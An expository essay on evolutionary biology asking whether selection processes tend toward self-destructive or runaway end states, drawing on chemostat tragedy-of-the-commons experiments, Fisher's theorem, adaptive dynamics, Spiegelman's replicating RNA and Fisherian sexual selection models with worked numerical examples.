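# Whether selection processes tend toward self-destructive or runaway end states

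## What selection is, and what a self-destructive end state would be

Natural selection is the process in which types that leave more copies of themselves become more common. Biologists usually use it to explain why organisms suit their surroundings so well. A type may also multiply faster than its rivals by using up, or failing to maintain, something they all need. Its spread then leaves the whole population worse off or extinct. Evolutionary theorists have discussed this possibility since the 1930s. They disagree about how common it is, and whether it is an accident of particular circumstances or something selection tends to produce.

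One clear case is the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which can live on protein if its cells release an enzyme that digests the protein outside the cell. Every cell nearby can absorb the products, including cells that make no enzyme. In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster grew the bacterium in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of fresh medium and outflow of culture, so that cells which divide too slowly wash out. Populations made up entirely of enzyme producers held a high density. Mutants that don't make the enzyme outgrow producers when the two grow together, because they spend no resources making it, but they can't live on protein without producers. When the researchers added these mutants, the population collapsed.

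### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions: individuals differ, their differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. When all three hold, the population changes. The term "selection process" covers anything that meets these conditions.

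The list allows inheritance through genes or through culture. It also doesn't require scarce resources. Lewontin pointed out that two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The units don't have to be alive either. He described experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules, given building blocks and a copying enzyme, evolved in a test tube. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both took one minute.

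Researchers have to establish case by case whether a given set of firms or molecules meets the three conditions, rather than assume that everything evolves. Lewontin remarked that biologists had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism but almost no direct verification of it. A later workshop report, *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, adds that "individuals" and "heritable differences" are still biological notions, which need more formal definitions before other disciplines can use them.

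### Relative and absolute fitness

Relative fitness is how fast a type multiplies compared with its rivals. Absolute fitness is how fast it multiplies in itself. The two can part company, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 producers and 500 non-producers share a vessel, and let *p* stand for the producers' share of the population. In each round a producer leaves 1.2*p* copies of itself on average. A non-producer, which spends nothing on enzyme, leaves 1.5*p*. Producers on their own would grow by 20% a round until they filled the vessel. Together, the two types fare like this:

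| Round | Producers | Non-producers | Total | Non-producers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 375 | 675 | 56% |
| 2 | 160 | 250 | 410 | 61% |
| 3 | 75 | 146 | 221 | 66% |

A non-producer leaves a quarter more copies than a producer in every round, so its relative fitness stays at 1.25. Its absolute fitness starts at 0.75 and keeps falling. Selection changes each type's share of the population according to relative fitness alone, so non-producers steadily become more common even though they cannot sustain the population. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which each individual gains by overusing or underproviding something that all depend on.

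According to Lynn and colleagues, many microbiologists have inferred a tragedy of the commons from relative fitness alone, and very few have shown a population actually dying out. The equipment is part of the reason. On a plate or in a closed flask, a population grows until the food runs out and then stops growing. Non-producers can halt growth there, but the cells remain, so these experiments would never show an extinction.

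In the table, each type's success depends on *p*. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's success depends on how common it and its rivals are, and Lewontin thought this might be the usual case. In the vessel, this dependence affects both types alike, so their ranking never changes, but in other cases the ranking reverses. For example, when daughters are scarce, parents who produce daughters have more grandchildren, so daughters become less scarce.

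The geneticist Sewall Wright was the first to note that frequency-dependent selection can lower a population's average fitness. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, give a simple model of how this happens. With example numbers filled in, let type A have a fitness of 2 − 0.4*p*, where *p* is A's share of the population, and let type B have a fixed fitness of 1.8. While A is rare, it is fitter than B, so it spreads until *p* = 0.5, where the two types are equally fit. Average fitness starts at 1.8, rises to 1.825 when A makes up a quarter of the population, and then falls back to 1.8 as selection carries A past the mixture with the highest average.

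Selection can act on several kinds of unit at once, such as genes, cells, organisms, groups and species. The level of selection is the kind of unit whose differences in survival or reproduction drive the change, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin gives the example of a set of genes in the house mouse. In males with one copy of such a gene, sperm that carry it do better than sperm that don't, so these males pass it to more than half of their offspring. Mice with two copies die or are sterile. If a gene of this kind that causes sterility completely takes over a small population, the population will die out. Calling selection "self-destructive" therefore requires specifying what gains and what perishes, because the two may be at different levels.

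### Fisher's theorem and Haldane's objection

The best-known reason for expecting selection to improve things is a theorem in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, by the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher (1930). Fisher measured fitness as the rate at which numbers grow or shrink at current birth and death rates. He proved that selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the spread in fitness that comes from the average effects of genes. With two types A and B, at shares *p* and 1 − *p* and with fitnesses *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub>, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*)(*W*<sub>A</sub> − *W*<sub>B</sub>)². The fitness difference is squared because it determines both how fast the better type gains share and how much each gain adds to the average. Because a square cannot be negative, selection never contributes to a fall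 in average fitness.

The theorem does not guarantee progress, because it covers only the effect of changing shares while the fitness of each type stays fixed. In the vessel, the average multiplier in the first round is 0.675. If the two types kept their first-round multipliers of 0.60 and 0.75, the shift toward non-producers would raise the average to 0.683, as Fisher's reasoning predicts. The actual average in the second round is 0.607, because fewer producers make less enzyme. Svensson and Connallon write the full change in average fitness as Fisher's variance plus a second term for the effect of changing frequencies on fitness itself. The second term can be positive or negative, and if it is negative enough, average fitness falls.

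Fisher knew that his theorem left something out, and he called it the deterioration of the environment. Climates shift. Enemies and competitors evolve too. A growing population makes life harder for its own members. He put these together in an equation for the average rate of increase, *M*:

d*M*/d*t* = *W* − *D* − *M*/*C*

Here *W* is the gain from selection, *D* is the loss from deterioration, and *C* is a length of time that reflects how readily the population expands when its fitness improves. If all three stay constant, *M* settles at *C*(*W* − *D*), so the population grows when *W* exceeds *D* and shrinks when *D* exceeds *W*. When Fisher compared his theorem with the second law of thermodynamics, the first difference he listed was that species can go extinct, although they may be expected to keep improving until they do.

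In Fisher's account, most of the deterioration comes from outside the species, from weather and rivals. J. B. S. Haldane (1932), in *The Causes of Evolution*, described a source of harm within it. He thought most Darwinian arguments contained a hidden fallacy, that selection always makes an organism fitter in its struggle with the environment. He accepted this for rare, scattered species, but argued that members of a dense species compete with one another, and that what helps the individual may then prove "ultimately disastrous for the species". He pointed to fossil lineages that grew enormous horns and spines before they vanished, and suggested that these had driven some of them to extinction.

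Haldane called these fossil cases "somewhat uncertain", and said that proving the point even for the peacock would require figures on the lifespan and offspring of long-tailed and short-tailed birds. So he turned to pollen, for which he had numbers. In maize, pollen grains carrying one particular gene fathered only 62% as many seeds as grains without it. A gene that speeds up the growth of pollen tubes should therefore spread even if it does moderate harm to the adult plant. He had once believed such genes were overwhelmingly important, but gave up the idea after working out that the intensity of selection rises far more slowly than the number of competing grains. The pollen data show that genes affect competition within a species, but the damage to the adult plant is inferred from them, and the extinction of a species through such damage requires a further inference.

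### Where a selection process can end up

A selection process can reach a stable state, as when the two sexes become equal in number and neither kind of offspring has an advantage. It can cycle indefinitely, as when a parasite attacks the most common type of host until that type becomes rare, then attacks the type that replaces it as the most common. It can run away, meaning that change in a trait strengthens the selection that produces it. In Fisher's example, a female preference for showy males favours showier males, which in turn favours a stronger preference. Selection can also end in collapse, as it did for the bacteria in the chemostat.

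These outcomes can overlap, but one does not imply another. A resting point may be bad for the population, as the model with types A and B shows. A runaway may stop long before it kills anything. The chemostat population died without a runaway, since the non-producers had only a steady advantage over their neighbours.

What collapses also matters. Sometimes only a trait's function is lost. Haldane noted that many birds have lost the power of flight and, in his view, gained nothing in exchange, yet their lineages survived. A population can die while its species flourishes elsewhere, as with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The loss of a species is a larger event and much harder to trace to a cause. The biosphere, meaning all life on a planet, could also collapse, and so could civilisation, even if the people in it survived. Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. Microbiologists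 can run a chemostat experiment four times, but people who study biospheres have only one example, which has not collapsed.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that selection *can* destroy what it acts on. One well-controlled case is enough to establish this, if researchers track absolute numbers and keep a comparison population without the destructive type, as in the chemostat experiment. The theoretical counterpart is evolutionary suicide, in which a viable population goes extinct because of its own adaptation. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg has described how models produce it.

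To show that selection *often* destroys populations, we would need to know what share of the populations in which a harmful type could have spread died out. Nobody has such a figure for nature. The population geneticist Russell Lande, whom Svensson and Connallon quote, reasoned that maladaptive evolution must be "a fairly frequent event" because dominance hierarchies and similar contests are not uncommon. This is an argument from plausibility, and a maladapted population does not necessarily go extinct. *Consumed to death*, published in TheScienceBreaker, describes experiments in which about a quarter of the soil microbes tested poisoned themselves with their own waste. This is an actual count, but the researchers were measuring what existing microbes do to their surroundings, so it does not establish whether selection made them that way. *Cheating Promotes Coexistence in a Two-Species One-Substrate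 Culture Model*, however, points to several experimental systems that look very like a tragedy of the commons and still persist. Lynn and colleagues also describe escapes from such tragedies as not uncommon, and the causes they list include population structure and toxins that punish non-producers.

The claim that selection tends toward destruction by its nature is about mechanism, so its defenders would have to derive the harm from the three conditions themselves, or from those conditions plus something that nearly always accompanies them. The conditions alone are not enough, because in Lewontin's surplus broth the faster strain takes over and nothing suffers. The defenders also need a link between a type's success and damage to something shared. Haldane's argument about density is the natural candidate, since successful populations become crowded. Even then, the link would have to do harm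 more often than good. Svensson and Connallon find both effects in theory. In their own model, competition that favours ever larger trait values usually lowers the rate of environmental change that a population can survive, though in some conditions it rescues a population that would otherwise have died out.

The strongest claim is that selection *must* eventually destroy what it acts on. No number of cases could establish this; it takes a proof that rules out every other outcome. Selection must also cause the destruction, so a species wiped out by an asteroid is no evidence either way. Such proofs do exist for particular models. *The tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* proves that if non-producers of a public good are present at the start, they and the producers both eventually go extinct. The proof assumes, among other things, that the two types share the same growth function and that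 the public good is essential for growth. When Lynn and colleagues compared a model of this sort with living bacteria, it predicted the fate of the whole population well, but it failed to track the two types within it until the researchers allowed for new mutations. The proof covers two fixed types in a stirred vessel, so it does not establish what happens where new types keep arising and populations can spread out.

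## Where selection comes to rest, and why that need not be good for the population

Theorists use invasion fitness to follow a population in which new types keep arising. Invasion fitness is the growth rate of a rare new type in an environment set by the established type, called the resident. The resident has already filled that environment or eaten down its food, so its own long-run growth rate there is zero. A mutant is at first too rare to alter the environment. If it can grow there, it spreads and often replaces the resident. The new resident feeds or crowds differently, so the next mutant faces a different environment.

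When mutations are rare and small, these replacements add up to a nearly smooth path. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, describe the path of a trait *x* with one equation:

d*x*/d*t* = ½ *μσ*² *N*\*(*x*) *g*(*x*)

Here *μ* is the probability that an offspring is a mutant, *σ*² is the variance of the mutational steps, and *N*\*(*x*) is the number of residents once their population has settled. The last term, *g*(*x*), is the selection gradient, which measures how steeply invasion fitness rises as a mutant's trait increases from the resident's value. The first three terms affect only the speed of change. The sign of *g* gives the direction, and the trait stops moving where *g* is zero. The equation leaves out most of genetics and assumes a large population that settles between replacements.

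### Reaching a point and staying there

An evolutionary attractor is a state toward which selection moves a population from nearby states. Mutants can sometimes still invade a population that has reached one, because their success depends on the residents around them, and the residents change as the population approaches the attractor. How mutants fare while the residents are still some way off determines whether selection moves the population toward the attractor, but not whether mutants can invade once it arrives.

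An invented formula shows this. The trait is measured so that the point in question is 0, and a mutant with trait *y* has an invasion fitness of (*y* − *x*)(*y* − 2*x*) among residents with trait *x*. With residents at 1, a mutant at 0.9 has a fitness of (−0.1)(−1.1) = 0.11 and spreads, while a mutant at 1.1 has a fitness of (0.1)(−0.9) = −0.09 and dies out. The pattern is mirrored below 0, so selection brings the trait to 0 from either side. But among residents at 0, a mutant's fitness is *y*², which is positive for every mutant.

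At a point like this, the population can split into two types, one on each side of it, that evolve further apart. Each type increases in number when it is rare, so neither eliminates the other. Theorists call this evolutionary branching, and Dieckmann and Ferrière treat it as a possible origin of new species.

Reversing the sign of the formula gives the opposite case. No mutant can invade a population at 0, but selection moves any population near 0 further away. The theorists Nowak and Sigmund called such a point a Garden of Eden, because a population can be at it only if it started there.

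Two types can coexist only if the environment affects them in more than one way. In a model that Dieckmann and Ferrière describe, animals breed once, at age one or at age two. Waiting can bring more offspring, but the animals that wait crowd one another. If nearly all the animals wait, breeding early may become better, and selection can settle on a mixture. More generally, the number of types that coexist at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of environmental variables through which they affect one another's growth (Kisdi and Geritz 2016).

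In some populations, selection never comes to rest. Each male side-blotched lizard defends a territory, guards mates or sneaks matings. Territorial males spread faster than guarders when guarders are common, guarders spread faster than sneakers when sneakers are common, and sneakers spread faster than territorial males when territorial males are common. Because each strategy loses to one of the others, no measure of quality could rank the three from worst to best, and selection among them does not maximise anything.

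### Consumers that deplete their resource

A simple model shows how selection can reduce a population without a rival species or a change in the weather. Let *R* be the amount of a resource and *N* the number of consumers, both in arbitrary units:

d*R*/d*t* = *R*(1 − *R*/10) − *aRN*

d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*aR* − 0.1)

With no consumers, the resource would grow to 10. The attack rate *a* measures how quickly a consumer finds food, and consumers die at a rate of 0.1. Their numbers hold steady when *aR* = 0.1, so residents leave an amount *R* = 0.1/*a* uneaten. A mutant with a different attack rate *a*′ has an invasion fitness of *a*′*R* − 0.1 in that environment, which is positive if and only if *a*′ is higher than *a*. Mutants that find food faster therefore replace the residents again and again, with these results:

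| Attack rate | Resource left | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 |

The number of consumers peaks at 25, when the resource is at 5. But the condition for invasion does not depend on the total number of consumers, so selection moves the attack rate past the value that produces this peak.

The population dwindles but crosses no threshold, because the equations have a viable equilibrium with some consumers however high the attack rate climbs. The decline also slows. In this model the selection gradient equals *R*, so by Dieckmann and Ferrière's equation the attack rate rises at a speed proportional to *N* times *R*. That product is 96 when the resource is at 4 and 9 when it is at 1. A very small real population could still die out by chance, which the equations ignore.

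As written, the model has no resting point, because a higher attack rate has no drawback. It gains one if fast foraging is dangerous, for example if the death rate is 0.05 + 20*a*². The residents then leave (0.05 + 20*a*²)/*a* of the resource, and a mutant can invade only if it can live on less than that. This amount is lowest at an attack rate of 0.05, where it equals 2. Selection moves the population toward that rate from either side, and no mutant can invade once the population has reached it. That population has 16 consumers. One with an attack rate of 0.01 would have 48, but any mutant with a slightly higher rate would replace them.

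### What selection maximises

In both versions of the model, the environment affects a consumer's growth only through one number, *R*. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, analysed the general case in which one number is enough. Each type has a break-even level, at which it neither grows nor shrinks. Residents hold the environment at their own break-even level, so a mutant can invade only if it breaks even in a poorer one. Each replacement therefore leaves the environment poorer, and selection stops when no available type could live in a worse one. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation principle, or *Verelendungs* principle, after the German word for impoverishment.

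They also proved that selection maximises some fixed quantity, whatever limits there are on the available traits, if and only if a single number is enough to describe the environment in this way. That quantity is then the ability to cope with a poor environment. So evolution optimises in exactly the cases where it leaves conditions as bad as the survivors can bear.

Selection can worsen conditions for individuals without shrinking the population. Metz and colleagues give the example of birds that compete for nest sites. To add some illustrative numbers, suppose there are 100 sites with one breeder each, every breeder raises three young, and half of all birds survive the winter. In spring, 200 birds compete for the 100 sites. If selection raises the number of young from three to five, 300 birds compete for them. The number of breeders stays the same, but a bird's chance of getting a site falls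 from a half to a third.

What selection maximises also depends on whether crowding kills juveniles, adults or both. Metz and colleagues consider an animal that produces offspring faster the later it matures, at a rate equal to its age at maturity minus one. Without crowding, juveniles and adults both die at a rate of 0.25. If crowding raises only the adult death rate, their formulas give an evolved age at maturity of 5. If it raises both death rates equally, the age is about 3.1, and if it raises only the juvenile death rate, the age is about 2.4. Selection maximises a different quantity in each case, so a biologist who assumed the wrong one would predict the wrong age at maturity.

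Dieckmann and Ferrière expect a single number to be enough almost nowhere in nature, since real organisms affect one another through many variables. Metz and colleagues likewise suspected that optimisation is so common in published models because of how theorists build them. Optimisation is "infinitely rare" among possible models, but this mathematical result is weaker than it sounds. Dieckmann and Ferrière note that some environmental variables matter much more than others, so one of them may give a good approximation. Birch (2015) sensibly concludes from the wider debate that biologists should look for maximisation principles that hold under stated conditions, then show that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) report that recent work finds optimisation to be rare at larger scales too, including in whole ecosystems.

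Optimisation is rare, and so is strict pessimisation. When several environmental variables are involved, selection may worsen some and improve others, so the steady impoverishment in the consumer model is not a general law. Optimisation does not guarantee safety either. In one of Dieckmann and Ferrière's models, selection maximises both the growth rate and the average population size, but the population swings more and more widely until its low points approach zero.

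### Copying without function

Experimenters can prevent residents from spoiling their surroundings by repeatedly moving them to fresh ones. Sol Spiegelman's group did this with the RNA molecules that Lewontin cited, in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967). They mixed RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with building blocks and the copying enzyme, replicase. After 20 minutes they moved 8% of the mixture to a fresh tube, and they repeated this through 74 transfers, shortening the wait in stages to 5 minutes. RNA that finished copying sooner contributed more molecules to the next tube.

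Inside a bacterium, the virus's RNA must carry instructions for building new viruses, including part of the replicase. In the tube, the researchers supplied the replicase, so most of those instructions only made the molecule slower to copy. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce viruses. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length. According to the 2016 review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, it had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that replicase recognises. The shortened RNA took up building blocks 2.6 times as fast as the original and needed 17% as many for each copy, so it multiplied 15 times as fast.

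Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, put the RNA's length at 3,600 units before the 1967 experiment and 550 after. *Viruses and Evolution* gives the full viral RNA as 4,217 units and the final molecule as 218. The figure of 218 doesn't fit the reports by Spiegelman's own group.

RNA copied in a test tube does not lose its function immediately. In 1965, Spiegelman ran fifteen transfers and ended with RNA that still produced viruses, according to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*.

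Two later results suggest that short, fast-copying RNA is an attractor. Levisohn and Spiegelman selected RNA in mixtures short of one building block. Under that shortage, the resulting variant doubled in 1.16 minutes, while a variant from a normal mixture took 1.81. The two were the same length, so selection was still improving the molecules after they had stopped shrinking. According to *Viruses and Evolution*, the chemist Manfred Eigen began with replicase and building blocks but no RNA, and the self-copying RNA that arose evolved into a form similar to Spiegelman's.

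This end state did no harm to the population in the tube, which grew faster than ever, but the RNA had lost an ability it would need anywhere else. The loss is more serious when the RNA has to provide its own replicase, as in the experiments in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*. The researchers supplied the machinery for making proteins and enclosed the RNA in tiny droplets. Shorter RNAs without a working replicase gene appeared spontaneously and relied on the replicase that other RNAs provided. These parasites did not wipe out their hosts. *Relaxed Substrate Specificity in Qβ Replicase through Long-Term In Vitro Evolution* reports that RNAs with the replicase gene were still present alongside parasites after 115 rounds.

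### Tragedies that stop short of extinction

Parasitic RNAs exploit something that every molecule in the droplet needs, much as the non-producing bacteria did in the chemostat. *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of tragedy. In a component tragedy, competition between individuals reduces the resource they share without exhausting it, so the group survives but does less well than it could have. In a collapsing tragedy, the resource disappears, and a population that cannot live without it dies out. The consumers in the model end up in a component tragedy.

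Rankin and colleagues also count restraint as a resource. Trees compete for light by growing tall trunks, which use material they could have put into seeds. A forest of short trees would receive just as much light, but a taller mutant would shade its neighbours and spread. The trees lose the benefit of not having to compete, though they don't use up the sunlight.

The same kind of conflict can either weaken a colony or destroy it. In *Melipona* bees, more females develop into queens than is good for the colony, but enough become workers to keep it going. In the Cape honey bee, workers can abandon their work to lay eggs, and the colony collapses.

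Measuring a component tragedy requires comparing the group with one whose members all act for the common good. Such a group may never have existed, and Rankin and colleagues admit that there are many possible answers to what it would look like. It is therefore easier to show that competition harms a group than to show how much.

Competition may stop escalating because its rewards shrink. An animal gains little from holding more territory than it can search for food. Conflict can also limit itself by reducing the population, since individuals with fewer rivals may gain less by fighting. Neither effect is certain to stop the escalation. In the first version of the consumer model, the advantage of a higher attack rate shrinks as food runs down but never disappears.

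Rankin and colleagues list 27 cases in which researchers applied the idea of a tragedy of the commons to evolution. Something prevents the tragedy in 13 of them. Another 12 are component tragedies, and two are collapses, one of which is only a theoretical prediction. So when selection harms a group in these studies, it usually comes to rest before destroying the group. But we can't tell from the list how often tragedies in nature end in extinction. It includes only studies that explicitly used the term "tragedy of the commons", and Rankin and colleagues point out that a collapse often destroys the group a biologist would need to study.

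## Runaway selection and what stops it

In a runaway, each increase in a trait strengthens the selection for a further increase, unlike in the consumer model, where each rise in the attack rate weakened it. Most of the theory concerns Fisher's example of showy males and the females that prefer them.

### How preference and ornament reinforce each other

Suppose male birds differ in tail length, females differ in how strongly they prefer long tails, and offspring partly inherit both traits. The females with the strongest preference tend to mate with the longest-tailed males. Their offspring tend to inherit genes for both long tails and the preference, though only sons show the tail and only daughters show the preference. After some generations, a bird with genes for a long tail is more likely than average to have genes for preferring one.

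Mate choice produces the association even between genes on different chromosomes, as Mead and Arnold (2004) point out in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*. According to *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, a single gene that affects both traits is a less likely cause, because the senses and nerves a female uses to judge a male usually have little to do with how he grows his ornament.

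Once the association exists, selection on tails also changes preferences. If long-tailed males win more matings, genes for long tails spread, and genes for the preference spread with them, even though a choosy female has no more offspring than other females. As the average preference strengthens, long-tailed males win still more matings. *Geography, assortative mating, and the effects of sexual selection on speciation* describes this as a feedback loop.

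Fisher thought females' preference for long tails might begin because slightly longer tails helped males survive. Once the preference was common, tails could grow well past the best length for survival, as long as the extra matings made up for the extra deaths. If nothing checked the process, he argued, its speed would be proportional to how far it had already gone, so the tails would grow exponentially.

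His argument was verbal, and theorists could not confirm it until Lande's *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits* (1981), which treats ornaments and preferences as traits that depend on many genes. In Lande's model, males contribute only genes to the next generation, every female mates, and a female's choice affects neither her survival nor her number of young. In 1982, Mark Kirkpatrick published a model with one gene for each trait. Both models have a line of equilibria instead of a single one. For each average strength of preference, there is an ornament size at which the extra matings exactly offset the extra deaths. Nothing in these models holds a population at one point on the line, so the population can drift along it by chance (Lande and Arnold, 1985). Two separated populations of one species could therefore end up with quite different ornaments.

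According to Mead and Arnold, two-gene models like Kirkpatrick's cannot produce a runaway because they don't allow traits to keep changing. In Lande's model, a population may approach the line of equilibria or accelerate away from it.

### When the process runs away

A reduced version of Lande's model shows what decides between the two. Let *z* be the average ornament, measured from the size that is best for survival, and let *y* be the average preference. The selection gradient on the ornament is

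*b* = *y* − 0.5*z*

The preference pulls the ornament upward, and deaths among males pull it back toward zero. Each generation, *z* changes by 0.4*b* and *y* changes by *Bb*. The 0.4 reflects how much the ornament varies genetically, and *B* reflects how strongly offspring inherit ornament and preference together. (In Lande's equations, these numbers are half the genetic variance of the ornament and half its covariance with the preference, because each trait shows in only one sex.)

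The gradient itself therefore changes by *Bb* − 0.5 × 0.4*b*, or (*B* − 0.2)*b*. If *B* is 0.1, it shrinks by a tenth every generation. If *B* is 0.3, it grows by a tenth. Starting with no ornament and a preference of 1, the two cases develop like this:

| Generation | Gradient, *B* = 0.1 | Ornament, *B* = 0.1 | Gradient, *B* = 0.3 | Ornament, *B* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
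| 10 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 22.9 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 3.8 | 17.4 | 65.8 |

With *B* at 0.1, the ornament settles at 4. If offspring did not inherit the traits together, the preference would stay at 1 and the ornament would stop at 2. The association between the traits can double an ornament without any runaway, so a large ornament is not evidence that a runaway took place.

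*Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* states Lande's condition in a general form, using the ratio of the covariance between ornament and preference to the genetic variance of the ornament. A runaway follows if this ratio, multiplied by the strength of sexual selection, exceeds the strength of natural selection. In the example, sexual selection has a strength of 1 and natural selection a strength of 0.5, so the ratio must exceed 0.5 for a runaway. It is 0.25 in the stable case and 0.75 in the runaway case.

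Nobody knows how often real populations meet this condition. Mead and Arnold reviewed the roughly 20 models built on Lande's and found that a runaway was possible in every scenario. They still suspected that stable outcomes are more common in nature, because these require less extreme genetic values. Researchers have measured the genetic association between ornament and preference in several animals, including fruit flies, crickets, guppies and sticklebacks. But checking Lande's condition also requires measuring the strengths of selection. The models also assume that variances and covariances stay constant while the traits evolve a long way, which nobody had tested for ornaments and preferences when Mead and Arnold wrote.

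*Runaway Sexual Selection without Genetic Correlations* argues that a runaway can start without the genetic association if females adjust their choices to the males around them.

### What brings it to an end

Fisher expected any runaway to stop soon. Long tails, for example, might kill so many males that the deaths offset the extra matings. Or so few males might survive to the breeding season that nearly all of them found mates, and being preferred would then give a male little advantage. He thought the stable period afterwards would last far longer than the runaway, so most living species would already have reached it.

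Being choosy can also reduce a female's fitness, since inspecting many males takes time and may expose her to predators. In *Sexual selection and the evolution of costly female preferences* (2000), the biologist Troy Day noted that in standard models any such reduction, however small, prevents lasting exaggeration of the ornament. Suppose that in the example with *B* = 0.1, selection against choosiness removes 0.1% of the average preference each generation. The ornament still grows to about 3.7 in some 40 generations, but then shrinks, halving about every 340 generations. Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski found the same fast rise and slow return in *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection* (2013), using a model based on one that Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee published in 1991.

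Such a small penalty for choosing is too weak to stop a true runaway. With *B* at 0.3, the ornament still eventually grows by almost 10% a generation. Tazzyman and colleagues regard endless growth as biologically impossible, and expect the penalty for carrying the ornament to rise ever more steeply until it stops the process. Subtracting 0.001*z*³ from the gradient adds a penalty of this kind, which is 0.008 when the ornament is at 2 but exceeds 5 when it is at 17.5. With this term and no penalty for choosing, selection on the ornament strengthens for 13 generations and then weakens, and the ornament settles at about 17.5.

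If choosing is also costly, the preference slowly weakens and the ornament shrinks with it for a few hundred generations. By the time the ornament has roughly halved, its cost no longer rises steeply enough to keep it stable. A new runaway then begins in the opposite direction, toward tails shorter than is best for survival, and later the process reverses again.

Theorists have found such cycles in several kinds of model. *Runaway ornament diversity caused by Fisherian sexual selection* (Pomiankowski and Iwasa, 1998) showed that when females judge several ornaments at once, a runaway may lead to a stable preference or to perpetual change. Mead and Arnold suggest that cycles might explain why ornaments are so diverse in newts, jumping spiders and birds that display in groups. The obvious test is to follow populations long enough to see whether ornaments grow and shrink.

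A symmetrical cycle like the one in the example should produce shrunken ornaments about as often as enlarged ones, but biologists don't see this. Tazzyman and colleagues surveyed 148 articles on mate preference, covering 97 species. In 34 of the 40 cases that involved a body structure, the preference was clearly for the enlarged form. Their explanation is that females can detect and compare large ornaments more easily.

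Theorists must also explain why costly preferences persist. Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee proposed that mutations shrink an elaborate ornament more often than they enlarge it, so selection on males continues and choosy females keep having more attractive sons. In Day's model, a costly preference evolves easily if the best male form varies across the species' range. Either process can maintain an exaggerated ornament long after the acceleration has ended.

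### Arms races and the Red Queen

Escalation can occur without a mating preference. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* derives a similar line of equilibria for males that assess each other before fighting, with the threat from rivals taking the place of female choice. Predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, can also enter arms races, in which an improvement on one side favours a counter-improvement on the other. If predators and prey both become a tenth faster, the predators catch about as many prey as before, but both species now put more energy into muscle. Each improvement raised relative fitness when it appeared, but neither species has gained a lasting advantage.

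In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), the palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that this happens throughout nature. He compiled the lifespans of thousands of fossil lineages and found that, within a group of related organisms, a lineage's chance of extinction hardly depended on its age. If adaptation made lineages steadily safer, old ones should have died out less often than young ones. Van Valen inferred that each species' gains are losses for others, so every species must keep evolving just to hold its position. He named this the Red Queen's hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

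If escalation gradually ruined lineages, old ones would die out more often than young ones, so a constant extinction risk also counts against that idea. But the pattern is only approximate, and later studies have found groups in which risk changes with age. It is also an average over many lineages, so a minority that escalated to extinction could go unnoticed.

Direct studies of arms races often show them slowing down. Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host–parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, followed a bacterium and a virus that infects it. At first, the range of viruses the bacteria could resist and the range of bacteria the viruses could infect both grew. This growth slowed, which the researchers attributed to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist, and selection increasingly favoured different specialised types at different times.

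An arms race can also stall when one side gets too far ahead. *Phenotypic mismatches reveal escape from arms-race coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008) compared poisonous newts in western North America with the garter snakes that eat them. At over a third of the sites, the snakes were so far ahead that neither species could currently exert selection on the other. A slightly more poisonous newt is no safer from a snake that can eat any newt in the area, so predation by these snakes doesn't select for stronger poison.

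### Does a runaway end in extinction?

In Lande's model, a runaway cannot reduce the number of offspring, however extreme the ornament becomes. If long tails kill half the males, the survivors mate with all the females, and the females have as many offspring as before. *Peak shifts and extinction under sex-specific selection* describes sexual selection in another of Lande's models as redistributing fitness among individuals without changing the average. A runaway can harm the population only if the male trait affects how many females survive or how many offspring they raise.

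Fossils suggest such effects may be important. *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (Martins et al., 2018) covers 93 species of these small crustaceans from the Late Cretaceous. Male ostracods need room in their shells for large reproductive organs, so the difference between male and female shells indicates how much males invest in mating. Estimated extinction rates were ten times higher in species with the highest male investment than in those with the lowest.

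This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns species that died out. It is still a correlation, and species whose males invested heavily in reproduction may have differed in other ways. The evidence also doesn't show that this investment was still increasing when the species disappeared. Heavy male investment may leave a species less able to cope when conditions change, in which case sexual selection raised the risk of extinction but something else caused it.

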